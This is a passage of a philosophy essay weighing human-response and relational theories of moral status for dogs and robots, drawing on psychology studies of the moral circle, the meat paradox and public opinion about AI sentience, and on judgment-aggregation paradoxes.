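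Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply to Sætra's objection about properties in their chapter, but not to this one. Their claim that duties could arise from an entity's interactions "with humans and other beings" does hint at an answer. If relations between animals counted, the view would be less human-centred, and a stray with puppies might have moral standing, though a stray that lived alone still wouldn't.

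### Caring about the dog as a duty to oneself

Svoboda considers the charge that it is selfish to spare an animal for the sake of one's own virtue. He answers that nobody can become benevolent without caring how animals fare, just as nobody can become a good friend while ignoring what his friend needs. The duty to improve one's character therefore requires sincere concern for the animal. Svoboda thinks it can also require active help, such as looking after an old dog, though a person who passes up a chance to help save a wetland isn't automatically to blame.

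This answers the charge of selfishness. People often start doing something for one reason and continue for another. A lonely man might join a choir to meet people and come to love singing. Similarly, a person may look after a dog for the dog's sake even if his duty to do so is a duty to himself.

But step 2 of the objection is about what makes cruelty wrong, not anyone's motives. As with Kant's duty to oneself, it is hard to explain, without appealing to the dog's own good, why concern for dogs is a virtue but concern for kettles isn't. The comparison with friendship makes this difficulty easy to miss, because everybody already agrees that friends matter for their own sake.

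So the reply helps views about character, including Kant's duty to oneself and Carruthers's account of sympathy. It meets the objection that they are selfish, but it meets the objection that they give the wrong reason only if their explanation includes the animal's good. It gives up the causal argument, on which any habit that kept people gentle with one another would work as well as concern for animals. It also doesn't help arguments from ownership or public benefit, since someone can respect a neighbour's ownership of a dog without caring about the dog.

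### Blackburn's two questions

Blackburn gives different answers to the questions of why people *judge* that kicking dogs is wrong and why it *is* wrong. A good explanation of the judgement would mention human sympathy and upbringing, while a good explanation of the wrongness would mention the dog's pain and consist mostly of facts a vet could supply.

For an expressivist such as Blackburn, the attitude behind the judgement can be disapproval of hurting dogs, whether or not people mind. Someone with this attitude will condemn the last human, because he judges her case by his present feelings, and his disapproval of cruelty doesn't depend on anyone else being left to mind. He can also consistently condemn cruelty to the repellent animal and regard his own disgust as a failing.

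The reply therefore works, but it defends only a theory about moral judgement. Blackburn can give the same answer as Singer when asked why the dog matters.

Lewis and Callicott can't use the reply so easily, because they hold that human responses make things valuable. Suppose the last human leaves the dog in a trap, and it lives for two days after she dies. With nobody left to value anything, Callicott's theory seems to imply that nothing about those two days is bad, even though the dog suffers as much as it did just before her death.

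Callicott could say that value depends on the feelings of people living now, who don't want dogs to die in traps at any time. This gives the right verdict, but Lewis thought that fixing the standard to people as they actually are made the worry harder to express without removing it. The dog's pain would still be bad because of something about *us*. To give Blackburn's answer, Callicott would have to stop saying that feeling creates value, and say only that feeling is how people come to care about wolves and forests.

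Critics of expressivism will add that a sadist has attitudes too, and ask what makes Blackburn's better. The question is fair, but it applies to murder as much as to kicking dogs, so it is no special reason to think that expressivists leave animals out.

### Human-based reasons as an addition

The philosopher Mary Anne Warren argued in a 1997 book that moral status has several sources. Her theory has seven principles, which in outline are:

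- Nobody should harm a living thing without a good reason.
- Nobody should be cruel to a sentient being.
- Moral agents have full and equal basic rights.
- Sentient human beings who are not moral agents have the same rights, as far as their capacities allow.
- Things that are important to an ecosystem have a stronger status than their own properties would give them.
- So do animals that belong to a community with human beings.
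- People should respect one another's views about what has moral status, as far as they feasibly and permissibly can.

The principle against cruelty protects the stray, the last human's dog and the repellent animal, however people feel about them. Ana's dog gets extra protection because it lives with her. Her robot gets a little protection from the principle of mutual respect, since Ben should take her view of it seriously, but the other principles take priority over that one.

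This is the most complete of the three replies, because it treats the animal's pain as itself a reason in every case. It keeps everything plausible in human-based views, including the reasons that come from Ana's attachment and from shared life with animals, but gives up their claim to explain by themselves why a sentient being matters. Coeckelbergh concedes this when he says that indirect arguments only add to direct ones. Kantians can concede it too. Sebo thinks that Kant's own principles require them to, and *A direct Kantian duty to animals* tries to accommodate the concession with a dualistic theory of value. However, this reply again requires people to find out which beings can suffer, which human-based theorists had hoped to avoid.

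Warren says that an animal in a human community has a *stronger moral status* than its own properties would give it. This is open to doubt, because Ana's dog would then have a higher status than the stray, though a kick hurts them equally. It would be better to say that Ana's bond with her dog gives her a special reason to care for it, as a father has for his child, and this would require little other change to Warren's theory.

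### Heirlooms, paintings and places

Suppose two watches are identical down to the scratches, and one of them belonged to your grandmother. If you could save only one from a fire, you would have a good reason to save hers. That reason comes from the watch's history with your family, not from anything about the watch as it is now. Relational theorists are right about the watches in a way they were not about the two dogs. A watch has no welfare, so a reason that comes entirely from the family doesn't leave anything out.

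The same goes for many machines. Barrow describes soldiers who gave a military robot called Boomer two medals and a funeral. They didn't do this for other robots of the same model, and they didn't need a theory of Boomer's mind to do it. Selling Boomer for scrap on the morning of the funeral would have wronged the soldiers, and that seems to be the only wrong involved.

A human-based reason to protect a painting can be a strict duty. Korsgaard suggests that if there is a law against defacing beautiful paintings, we don't owe obedience to the paintings, but presumably we owe it to other people. She lists cultural treasures and ecosystems, along with animals and embryos, among the things that fit badly into Kant's division between persons and mere means. Human-based reasons explain how a cathedral can be neither. It has no claims of its own, but people care about it, so nobody may use it however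 they like. The duty to those people goes beyond not upsetting them, as with Ana's claim to her dog's safety.

These reasons apply only while there are people to be affected. If the last human burns the last painting, nobody loses anything. Carruthers accepted that Astrid may throw darts at the *Mona Lisa*. Kant might say that the last human has failed to love something beautiful without wanting to use it, but this would be a criticism of her, not a claim that she wronged the painting. Many people will find this account sufficient for the painting but would not accept it for the dog.

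Places are more complicated because animals live in them. When a dam floods a valley, the families who farmed there lose their home and their parents' graves. Human-based reasons explain that loss well, but they don't explain what is bad about the valley's hares drowning.

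## How far human responses vary, and why

People would differ in how much they care about the hares. A farmer whose crops they eat might be glad to see them go, while someone who walks in the valley every week might be upset for months. These differences matter for any view that grounds moral status in human feeling. Callicott responds that nearly all human beings inherit the same basic sentiments. Psychologists have measured how much people's moral concern differs and what changes it. They record the status that people *ascribe* to an animal or a machine, so their results can't show whether the hares have moral status, unless ascribing it is enough to create it.

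### The size of the moral circle

The "moral circle" is Singer's image for the boundary around everything a person thinks deserves moral concern. Psychologists first studied it by asking people whether each thing was inside or outside. But concern comes in degrees, from granting something basic rights to feeling an obligation that overrides all others. *Moral expansiveness short form* (2018) gives this as the reason for the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which Crimston and colleagues published in 2016. People place 30 entities, including relatives, foreigners, villains, animals and plants, on a diagram of concentric circles. An entity scores three points in the inner circle, two in the outer circle, one at the fringes and none outside, so totals run from 0 to 90.

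In *Moral expansiveness around the world* (2023), Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues analysed the answers of 6,665 people at 41 universities in places including Nigeria, Peru, Japan and Scotland. The average score was 45.9, about the midpoint of the scale, with a standard deviation of 13.2. Country accounted for only about 4% of the variation. On these figures, the averages of two randomly chosen countries would differ by roughly three points, while the scores of two people from the same country would differ by roughly fourteen.

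Other facts about people don't predict their scores well either. Women scored about 1.4 points higher than men, and older people and those with less conservative economic views also scored slightly higher. But these characteristics, together with a country's wealth, quality of life, level of democracy and murder rate, accounted for less than 2% of the variation. People who trusted others more also had slightly wider circles of concern. Kirkland and colleagues measured trust and concern at the same time, so they can't say which influences the other.

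The 4% figure probably understates how much cultures differ. The participants were mostly students, with an average age under 22, and richer countries were overrepresented. A student in Nigeria and a student in Portugal may have more in common with each other than with farmers in their own countries. The figure is also based on total scores, so it shows that students' moral circles are about the same size in different countries, but not that they contain the same entities. Someone who puts every animal in the inner circle and every foreigner outside could get the same score as someone who does the opposite. Kirkland and colleagues cite research by Rottman and colleagues in which some people gave more moral worth to nature than to human outsiders, and others gave it less.

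It is also easy to put a forest in the inner circle of a diagram. High scorers on the scale do volunteer more and say they are more willing to make sacrifices for others, but someone who volunteers at a hospital might still be unwilling to give up anything for a forest.

### When people and wild animals compete

Larger differences appear when researchers ask people to choose. In *International disparities in conservation priorities*, Mutinhima, Sibanda and colleagues (2025) asked whose interests should come first when those of people and wild animals clash. They analysed 3,571 answers from ten groups. Five groups lived in wildlife-rich rural parts of Kenya, Tanzania and Zimbabwe, and the others in African cities and in urban and rural areas of Britain and the United States.

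Where people lived made a large difference to their answers, even after the researchers controlled for age, gender and education. Rural British people were the most inclined to put wild animals first, and rural Tanzanians the most inclined to put people first. Mokgweetsi Masisi, then president of Botswana, had claimed that Europeans value the lives of wild animals over the lives of African people. The results only partly support a division between continents, because Africans in cities answered more like the British and Americans than like most rural Africans. Answers from people in Mau, in southern Kenya, also did not differ significantly from British or American ones, which is surprising because the Ogiek people there are in dispute with the wildlife authorities over access to the forest.

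Mutinhima and colleagues suggest that people who live beside dangerous animals understand better what a clash of interests involves. Elephants and lions can kill people and ruin their livelihoods, and a person in a British village may never have had to consider this. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit Mau. The researchers compared places without separating people who had suffered such losses from neighbours who hadn't. They also questioned rural Africans in person and everyone else online, which may account for some of the difference.

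The researchers also asked whether individual animals or groups of animals should come first. People in Kariba, in northern Zimbabwe, gave the most priority to groups, and people in British cities gave the most to individuals. On this question, the people of Kariba were the closest to Callicott's land ethic, which protects ecological wholes before individuals. Yet they were also among the most inclined to put people before wild animals, while the British were more willing to put animals before people.

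These results are compatible with those of Kirkland and colleagues because the questions were different. A mother in Tanzania can place elephants well inside her moral circle and still think her child's safety comes first. Her answer shows how she ranks the two and what she has at stake, but it doesn't show that she thinks elephants don't matter.

### Opinions about machine minds

People disagree even more about machines, partly because they disagree about the facts. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals and 825 American adults chosen to represent the population. It defines "subjective experience" as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives things and can feel, for example, pleasure or pain. The table gives each group's median probability,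 with the mean in brackets.

| | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Some AI system had subjective experience in 2024 | 1% (12%) | 5% (16%) |
| One will have it by 2034 | 25% (34%) | 30% (36%) |
| One will have it by 2100 | 70% (61%) | 60% (58%) |
| No AI system will ever have it | 10% (29%) | 25% (37%) |

Opinions differ more within each group than between the two groups. Half of the AI researchers put the chance for 2024 at 1% or less, but the mean was 12% because a minority gave much larger numbers. For 2034, the standard deviation was over 30 percentage points in both groups. AI systems have become far more capable since these people answered in 2024, so their opinions may have changed.

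Some disagreement about how to treat machines would disappear if people agreed on how likely the machines are to have subjective experience. The median respondent in each group would want to be about two-thirds confident that a system had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration. Two people who share this standard will treat a chatbot differently if one thinks it almost certainly feels something and the other thinks it almost certainly doesn't.

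But Dreksler and colleagues also asked people to suppose they *were* confident that a system had subjective experience. Both groups were still largely divided over whether its welfare deserved protection for its own sake. They supported protecting such systems much less than protecting animals or the environment, and about as much as protecting businesses. Most, however, thought the systems should be accountable for what they do.

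This suggests that people could agree on the facts and still disagree about moral status. A defender of Lewis's formula could reply that people can answer a survey without vividly imagining a machine in pain, and that they might agree if they did imagine it properly. A survey of this kind can't rule that out.

### Wanting to eat the animal

A person's view of an animal can also depend on what she wants from it. Most people who eat meat also say that they care about animals, which psychologists call the "meat paradox". One way to ease this conflict is to think that the animals one eats don't have much of a mind.

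In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (2010), researchers gave people either dried beef or dried nuts to eat and then asked them about animals. Those who ate the beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general. They also gave a cow lower moral status, and since both groups judged the same cow, the difference came from the people. Eating beef also indirectly reduced people's belief that the cow had the mental states needed to suffer.

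In *Don't Mind Meat?*, Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2011) showed 66 students a lamb and a cow, and told them that one would move to another field to eat grass and the other would be slaughtered for meat. The students ascribed less mind to the animal that was going to be slaughtered.

This result has held up when repeated with more people. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the study with 959 American meat eaters, publishing their plan before they collected the data. The effect size, *d*, was 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 0.40 in the original. On a seven-point scale, the average rating fell from 4.81 for the grazing animal to 4.66 for the one on its way to slaughter. People therefore still accepted that lambs bound for slaughter have minds, but rated them slightly lower. Jacobs and colleagues did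 not retest the result with the dried beef, or a third study by Bastian and colleagues on people who expected to eat meat soon.

It is less certain that wanting to eat meat caused the difference. The description of the grazing animal mentions grass and other lambs or cows, which may bring to mind taste and pleasure, two of the capacities that people rated. The description of the slaughtered animal mentions only what people do to its body. This difference in wording might be enough to make someone with no wish to eat lamb rate the two animals slightly differently. Comparing meat eaters with vegetarians would help to settle this. Urban, Beran and colleagues (2022), in *Don't mind meat (replication of Study 2 from Bastian et al., 2012)*, registered a plan to test whether the effect is stronger in people who eat meat, as it should be if wanting to eat meat causes it.

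Jacobs and colleagues also repeated a survey in which people rated 32 animals on their mental capacities, how willing they would be to eat them, and how wrong it would be to do so. The correlation between average ratings of mind and wrongness was 0.83 across animals, where 1 would be a perfect match, but the correlation across people was only 0.24. So people on average think it more wrong to eat the animals they credit with richer minds, but a person who credits animals with richer minds than her neighbour does is only slightly more likely to think it wrong to eat them. The correlation between mind and willingness to eat was −0.45 across animals and nearly zero across people.

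Results also depend on which animals a study includes. Possidónio and colleagues used a list of mostly mammals and birds, and found no link between an animal's perceived mind and whether people would eat it. Culture probably matters too, since the Australians in the original study seemed more willing to eat kangaroo than the Americans in the replication. That difference is unlikely to come from Australians knowing more about kangaroos' minds.

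These experiments show that Hume had good reason to ask people to judge without reference to their own interest. They also show that this may be hard to do, because people's interest can affect what they believe about an animal as well as how much they care about it. Someone who honestly sets aside her liking for lamb may still rely on beliefs about lambs that her liking has shaped.

### Names, descriptions and pictures

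Researchers can also change people's responses without changing the entity or what people want from it. Darling and colleagues did this by introducing their robot bugs with a name and a backstory.

Ladak and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment in 2024 to find out which features of an AI system make people care about it. Participants judged a series of descriptions that varied in many features at once, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature contributed. A humanlike body, expressions of emotion, autonomy and behaviour that helped others all increased moral consideration. Because participants only read descriptions of the systems, the experiment does not show how they would treat a machine they had lived with for a year.

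Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, examined two of these features more closely. In four experiments, 2,702 American adults read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant that does calculations and searches for information. In the sentient version, a cool breeze gives Corion intense pleasure and leaves it content long afterwards. In the autonomous version, Corion switches itself on and decides to read about wind and heat instead of doing its calculations. Other participants read that Corion was both sentient and autonomous, or neither. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so any differences between the groups beyond chance must have come from the descriptions.

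In the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, whether Corion was sentient accounted for about half of the variation in how much mind people ascribed to it, after controlling for the effects of autonomy. It accounted for only about 2% of the variation in moral consideration. The two figures are hard to compare because the questions about mind were about Corion, while the questions about moral consideration were about robots and AI systems in general. Learning that one imaginary assistant is sentient gives people little reason to change their opinion of all the others, so the gap doesn't show that people will readily believe in a machine's mind but do little about it. A fairer comparison would have asked whether it was wrong for Corion's boss to make it work overtime, as happens in the story.

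People gave Corion the least moral consideration when it was described as neither autonomous nor sentient, and describing it as both raised consideration no more than describing it as one. Describing it as autonomous also made people see AI as more of a threat. Other results varied between experiments. For example, describing Corion as sentient increased support for bans on advanced AI in the second experiment, reduced it in the third and made no difference in the fourth. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that news about AI may have changed between the experiments, or that the labels "autonomous" and "sentient" confused people. A single experiment on attitudes to AI is therefore weak evidence about what people will think a year later.

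It can be reasonable to respond differently to a robot when its description changes. If Corion does feel pleasure, that is a good reason to treat it differently, so people who care more about the sentient Corion may be responding to something that matters. The experiments with Corion show that people treat sentience as relevant. But a name is no evidence that a robot can feel, and the experiment with the bugs shows that a story can have a similar effect when nothing about the robot has changed.

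Relational theorists would expect interacting with a machine to change the moral standing people give it. Lima and colleagues tested a version of this idea with an existing image generator trained on a large collection of paintings. In one experiment, 140 people looked at ten of its pictures and said how much each was worth, either before or after rating the system's mind. Seeing the pictures first did not significantly change how much people thought the system could feel, and the average rating was only 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 4. In another experiment, with 263 people, the researchers told some participants that others had valued the pictures very highly. These participants named higher prices but did not give the system higher moral standing.

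The order of the questions did affect how much people valued the system's pictures. People who rated the system's mind first valued its pictures at about $2,100 on average, while those who saw the pictures first valued them at about $3,200. Thinking about whether anyone was behind the pictures seems to have made people value them less, though the second experiment did not find this effect.

These results don't undermine Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's view. Pricing ten pictures on a screen is hardly a relationship, and Lima and colleagues acknowledge that the contact may have been too slight to matter. They also recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one. The system, built before 2021, could not talk to anyone. The experiments show that brief contact with a machine's work doesn't raise the machine's moral standing, but interacting with a companion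 that remembers its user's birthday might.

### How much of the pattern is shared

People's responses share some patterns, even though many things affect them. The Vegan Society's *Circles of Compassion* summarises the order that researchers usually find with the Moral Expansiveness Scale: family and friends first, then members of one's own group, outsiders, highly sentient animals, the environment, less sentient animals and finally plants. In *People Who Identify with All of Humanity*, Chinese participants sorted people into four tiers much as Americans do, with relatives at the centre and evildoers outside the boundary. Participants who identified more with humanity cared more about people in the middle tiers, and no less about their families.

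*A comparison of attitudes towards animal welfare* also found considerable overlap between British and Japanese zoo visitors' views on animal welfare. However, the researchers questioned people at only a few zoos, and people with no interest in animals don't usually visit zoos.

This shared order should encourage Callicott. People who rank the environment above less sentient animals may care about wholes such as ecosystems as well as sentient individuals, though they may also be thinking of their own air and water. But the order also reflects how close people are to others and what they think of them, not only what they believe matters for its own sake. People put evildoers outside the moral circle, for example, even though evildoers can suffer as much as anyone else and few philosophers would deny them moral status.

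Jaeger and Wilks (2023), in *The relative importance of target and judge characteristics*, give the best indication of how much people's moral concern is shared. They studied 836 people in the Netherlands, the United States, Britain and Australia, and separated three sources of variation. Some variation comes from the entity, as when nearly everyone cares more about a dog than a snail. Some comes from the person judging, because some people are more generous to everything. The rest comes from how particular people respond to particular entities, as when Ana cares more about snakes than pigeons and Ben does the opposite. All three sources were substantial, and these individual departures from the common ranking explained as much of the variation as either of the other two, even though the four countries are fairly similar.

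Callicott's argument requires nearly everyone to have inherited the same basic sentiments. A shared ranking doesn't show this, because surveys of adults can't separate what people inherit from what they learn. The argument also requires remaining disagreements to come from false or incomplete beliefs. The experiments with Corion give this some support, since people's concern changed when they learned something new about the machine. The survey of opinion about AI counts somewhat against it, because people who supposed that a machine had experiences still disagreed about what it was owed.

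Callicott's third requirement is that people with the same correct beliefs feel these sentiments about equally strongly. The differences between rural Britain and rural Tanzania would be evidence against this if the two groups shared the same beliefs, but nobody knows how far they did. People in Britain may know little about living with elephants, and people in Tanzania may be judging from what elephants have done to their neighbours. To test the requirement, researchers would have to give both groups the same information, check that they believed it, and ask them again whose interests should come first. If their answers still differed as much as before, Callicott could no longer attribute the disagreement to ignorance.

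## Whether variation between people makes the standard incoherent

Suppose researchers ran that test, and people who shared all the relevant beliefs about elephants still disagreed about what elephants are owed. A critic might conclude that no coherent standard can be based on human responses, since the same elephant would both matter and not matter. The charge of incoherence can refer to several different objections, and a theory can be open to one without being open to the rest.

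### Four faults

A standard for moral status might have any of these faults:

- *Contradiction*: it implies that the same entity has moral status and lacks it.
- *Relativity*: it implies that an entity has moral status for one person and not for another, and leaves nothing further to say about whether it has moral status.
- *Instability*: an entity can gain or lose moral status although nothing about the entity has changed.
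- *Unequal treatment*: of two entities that are alike in every way that seems relevant, one has moral status and the other doesn't.

A standard is incoherent in the strict sense only if it contradicts itself. It can give different answers for different people without doing so, just as "The station is nearby" is true for someone who lives next door to it and false for someone in another city. Its answer can also change when the being itself has not, as a house can lose half its value without any physical change. And a standard can be grossly unfair without contradicting itself, as a law that gave the vote only to people born on a Tuesday would be. These three faults may still be serious, because people appeal to moral status to settle what anyone may do to a being, at any time.

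### Scoring the two dogs and the robot

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen each score their concern for Ana's dog, the stray and the robot from 0 to 10, and a score of 5 or more is enough for moral status. Their scores could lead to a verdict in at least four ways. Each person's score could settle the matter for that person. A score of 5 or more from any one person could be enough for everybody. Or the verdict could depend on whether a majority give a score of 5 or more, or on whether the mean score is 5 or more.

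| | Ana | Ben | Chen | Any one person | Majority | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's dog | 9 | 1 | 4 | Yes | No | No (4.67) |
| The stray | 3 | 1 | 3 | No | No | No (2.33) |
| The robot | 9 | 1 | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes (5.33) |

If each person's own response settles the matter, Ana's dog and the robot have moral status by Ana's score, nothing has it by Ben's, and only the robot has it by Chen's. Leaving out the names produces a contradiction, because Ana's dog then both has moral status and lacks it. Putting them back removes the contradiction, since the dog has status *for Ana* but not *for Ben*, but moral status is then still relative to the person judging. Ana also treats the two dogs unequally, giving one 9 and the other 3 although they have the same capacities.

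The rule that any one person's concern is enough gives a single answer for each entity, so it avoids both contradiction and relativity. It has to work in one direction only, because if Ana's concern gave her dog moral status and Ben's indifference took it away, the contradiction would return. But the rule still treats the two dogs unequally, and it is unstable. Suppose Ana moves away and Dita, who scores Ana's former dog at 2, takes her place. The highest score is now Chen's 4, so the dog has lost its moral status even though nothing about the dog itself need have changed.

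The majority and the mean both protect the robot and neither of the dogs. The robot is protected because Chen's mild fondness for it puts it just over the line. If the robot feels nothing, this is a terrible result, and the standard is wrong, at least for anyone who thinks that suffering matters. But the standard doesn't contradict itself, and it gives Ana and Ben the same verdict.

When Dita replaces Ana, the dog's mean score falls from 4.67 to 2.33, but the dog still has no moral status under either rule. The robot keeps its status under the majority rule if Dita gives it at least 5, but under the mean rule only if she gives it at least 8. If she gave it a 6, it would have moral status under the majority rule but not under the mean rule.

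The majority and the mean treat the dogs equally here only by luck. If Chen spent an afternoon with Ana's dog and raised his score from 4 to 5, the dog would gain moral status under both rules, and the stray still wouldn't have it. So both rules are unstable and allow unequal treatment. They also bring back relativity between groups, because Ana could give her dog moral status by taking it to live on a street full of dog lovers. The mean has a further problem because it assumes that a 9 from Ana and a 9 from Chen would stand for the same amount of concern. Someone who scores everything generously has more influence on the result than someone who feels just as much but keeps high scores for emergencies.

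### Voting on linked claims

Majority voting can also lead to contradiction, even if every voter is consistent. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen act as judges and vote on three claims about Ana's dog:

| | The dog belongs to the community | Every member of the community has moral status | The dog has moral status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chen | No | Yes | No |
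| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Ben thinks the dog is a member of the community but that membership isn't enough for moral status. Chen thinks membership is enough but that the dog isn't a member. Neither they nor Ana have made a mistake in logic. Yet the majority accepts that the dog is a member and that every member has moral status, while denying that the dog has moral status.

Courts can run into the same problem when three judges vote on whether a defendant had a contractual duty, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is therefore liable. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem is general. Their theorem covers any method that accepts every combination of consistent individual opinions, counts everyone equally, and decides each claim in the same way, looking only at people's judgements on that claim. When the claims are linked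 as these are, no such method can guarantee a complete and consistent set of judgements for the group.

The group can avoid the inconsistency by voting on fewer claims. It could vote only on the first two and deduce the third, in which case the dog has moral status. Or it could vote only on the third, in which case the dog doesn't. Both procedures are consistent, but the dog's status now depends on which claims the group votes on. Majority voting on all three claims also stays consistent if the voters can stand in a row so that, on every claim, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. Ana, Ben and Chen can't do this, because each is alone on one of the claims, so all three would have to stand at an end of the row.

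The problem the theorem identifies also arises outside human-based views. A committee of zoologists voting on linked claims about whether crabs feel pain could reach inconsistent conclusions. Everyone would then know that at least one conclusion was false, but the vote wouldn't change whether crabs feel pain. The inconsistency is worse for a theory on which the vote *makes* the claims true, because a dog can't both have moral status and lack it.

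A human-emotion theorist can avoid this problem by letting people's responses settle only the status of each particular entity, and deriving any general claims from those results. This approach is consistent, but it means that people's support for a general principle, such as that every member of the community matters, would not count unless they also happened to care about each member.

### Reasons for one person and reasons for everyone

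Most of the published criticism is about relativity. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum argue that theories based on special relationships explain what reasons particular agents have, and so are not really accounts of moral status. If people have a reason not to kill a human infant because they belong to the same species community as the infant, a visiting Martian would lack that reason. Human beings would likewise have no such reason to spare an infant ape, however sophisticated adult apes turned out to be. But if the human infant has moral status, the Martian should also have a reason not to kill it.

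One response is to accept this. Jaworska and Tannenbaum note that the philosopher Warren Quinn, who defended a theory of this kind, gave up both the term "moral status" and the requirement of impartiality, and tried to explain only the strong rights that people usually associate with them. This is an honest position, and a relational theorist about robots could adopt it. But it would leave open what Ana can say to Ben when he picks up her robot and asks why he shouldn't drop it.

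Barrow presses this point against Gunkel with the example of Jibo, a home robot that its makers advertised as something between a thing and a family member. Barrow asks on what grounds a relational theorist could condemn a stranger who mistreats Jibo but has no relation to it or its owners. And when two people have conflicting relations with the same robot, the theory makes both of their verdicts true and doesn't tell anyone which to follow. Barrow quotes Kęstutis Mosakas, who says that without guiding principles we get "bogged down in a sea of relative judgements". In *Rights for Intelligent Robots?*, Mosakas (2024) treats partiality and relativism as separate problems for the relational view. This distinction is useful because Ana could favour her own dog over the stray even if everyone agreed with her.

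Barrow concludes that relationalism collapses into the view that no moral judgement is objectively true or false. I think that overstates the case.

It is an objective fact that Ana has lived with the robot and Ben hasn't, and a relational theorist can add that anyone with Ana's history would have Ana's reasons. The complaint about guidance is harder to answer. Under the theory, the robot matters for Ana, which she already knew, and doesn't matter for Ben. They can each act on this, just as two chess players can each try to win, but it doesn't settle their dispute.

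The theorist could instead say that one person's bond gives reasons to everyone. When one person buys a house, everyone else acquires a reason to stay out of it. Similarly, Ana's bond with her robot might give Ben, and even the Martian, a reason to treat the robot well for its own sake. Under this rule, any one person's concern is enough, which meets Jaworska and Tannenbaum's condition.

Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, shows what is wrong with it. Müller reconstructs the relational argument like this:

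1. If I feel responsibility towards something, it has moral status.
2. I feel responsibility towards robots.
3. So robots have moral status.

Müller is fond of nice pencils and expects other people to treat them with care. If "pencils" replaces "robots" in the argument, the argument is just as valid, the second premise is still true, and the conclusion is that pencils have moral status. Adding more people doesn't help. A society of pencil-worshippers could reasonably ask visitors to respect its pencils and customs, but not to conclude that pencils have moral status. Likewise, nobody should conclude that red-haired women lack moral status just because some society thinks so.

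Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would say that a relation involves more than a feeling of responsibility in one person, so the first premise is cruder than their views. But the example still presents a difficult choice. If concern creates reasons only for the person who feels it, then Ana's concern for her dog creates none for Ben. If concern creates reasons for everyone, then so does my concern for my pencils, unless dogs differ from pencils in some way that matters.

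Sætra's example of a castaway who befriends a volleyball makes the choice of rule look even odder. While the castaway is alone on the island, he is the whole population, so the volleyball has moral status under all four rules. If he brought it home to a town where nobody else cared about it, it would lose that status under the majority and mean rules.

### Pluralism and social facts

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that their critics understand relativism too narrowly. They cite Robert Scott, a scholar of rhetoric, who held that relativism allows for standards but requires people to establish them together and keep renewing them. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh prefer to call their own position pluralism, a term they take from the digital media ethicist Charles Ess. Ess argues that people in different cultures can share norms but interpret and apply them differently.

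They also draw on Coeckelbergh's argument that once people have established moral status through their language and practices, it is a social fact that individuals can't alter by changing their minds. Ben can't make a banknote worthless by disliking it, and if he thinks it is worthless, he is mistaken. Similarly, if everyone in the neighbourhood talks about and treats dogs as beings that matter, Ben's score of 1 doesn't change the dogs' moral status.

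This answers part of the objection well. It removes relativity between individuals, and it makes status much more stable, since practices usually change more slowly than moods. It also shows that Müller is wrong to claim that nobody can be right or wrong under relational theories, because Ben can be wrong about what his community recognises.

The community itself, however, can't be wrong. If its members treat some group of people as having no moral status, that is a social fact too. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that their approach allows people to criticise exclusion and abuse, and to some extent it does. A reformer can point out that the exclusion conflicts with other norms the community accepts, or that it serves the interests of those in power. But a reformer who says that the excluded people *already* have moral status would be saying something false, like someone who insists that seashells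 are legal tender in London. It is very hard to believe that the first people who opposed slavery were making a false claim of this kind.

Barrow doubts that pluralism helps. Pluralists usually hold that there are several basic values, which they can use to judge between competing opinions. Gunkel rejects any criteria that people fix before they enter into relations, so it isn't clear what he could use. If he supplies a criterion, he has the kind of central standard he objects to, and if he doesn't, the conflicting verdicts remain. Ess's idea of shared norms has the same problem. Suppose the neighbours all accept that nobody should be cruel, but disagree about whether this covers strays. They need to find out whether strays can suffer if the norm covers whatever can suffer, but if it covers whatever they choose to include, it can't help them decide whether to include strays.

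Instability could also affect human beings. *Dangerous liaisons* argues that social AI creates a problem for both relational and trait-based accounts of human moral status. On a relational account, a technology that changed how people come to respect one another might change their status. For example, people who get used to AI companions that never need anything might lose patience with neighbours who do. That would be a reason to worry about the companions, but not to think that the neighbours mattered less.

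### Correcting the responses

A stronger reply for human-emotion theorists is to count only the responses people would have after correction for ignorance and bias. Hume's general point of view, Smith's impartial spectator and Lewis's condition of vivid imagining are all ways of doing this. Such a correction should remove some of the variation psychologists have measured, such as the effect of eating beef on people's opinion of cows.

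Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen learn everything there is to know about the two dogs and the robot, imagine their lives as well as anyone can, and set aside what they stand to gain. Suppose also that the robot feels nothing. Their corrected scores may still differ. Ana might now give both dogs 8, Chen might give them 6, and Ben might give them 2 because he understands that they suffer but doesn't much care. The correction helps, since the stray now has the same score as Ana's dog, but the theorist still needs a rule for combining the scores. If the rule is to take the mean, both dogs score 5.33 and have moral status, but they would lose it if Chen were replaced by someone equally well informed who cared a little less and gave them 4.

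The corrected scores may instead converge. If all three people give both dogs 8 and the robot 1, every rule yields the same verdict, and none of the four faults remains. But they most likely agree because they are all now responding to the fact that dogs can suffer and the robot can't. An entity-based theorist will say that this fact was what mattered all along, and that the correction only helped people notice it.

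So corrected responses either differ between people, which brings back the old problems, or agree because they follow the features of the entity. The theorist can accept the second option and still keep the theory. People with normal sight agree that ripe tomatoes are red because of how tomato skins reflect light, yet being red may still be a matter of looking a certain way to creatures with eyes like ours. Similarly, human responses could follow suffering closely and still be what makes suffering matter.

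This position is coherent, and the dilemma doesn't refute it. But variation between people no longer plays any part in it, and it no longer offers a way to avoid hard questions about minds. It will imply the same conclusions about dogs and robots as a view based on sentience, so the remaining dispute is over which view gives the right reason for them.

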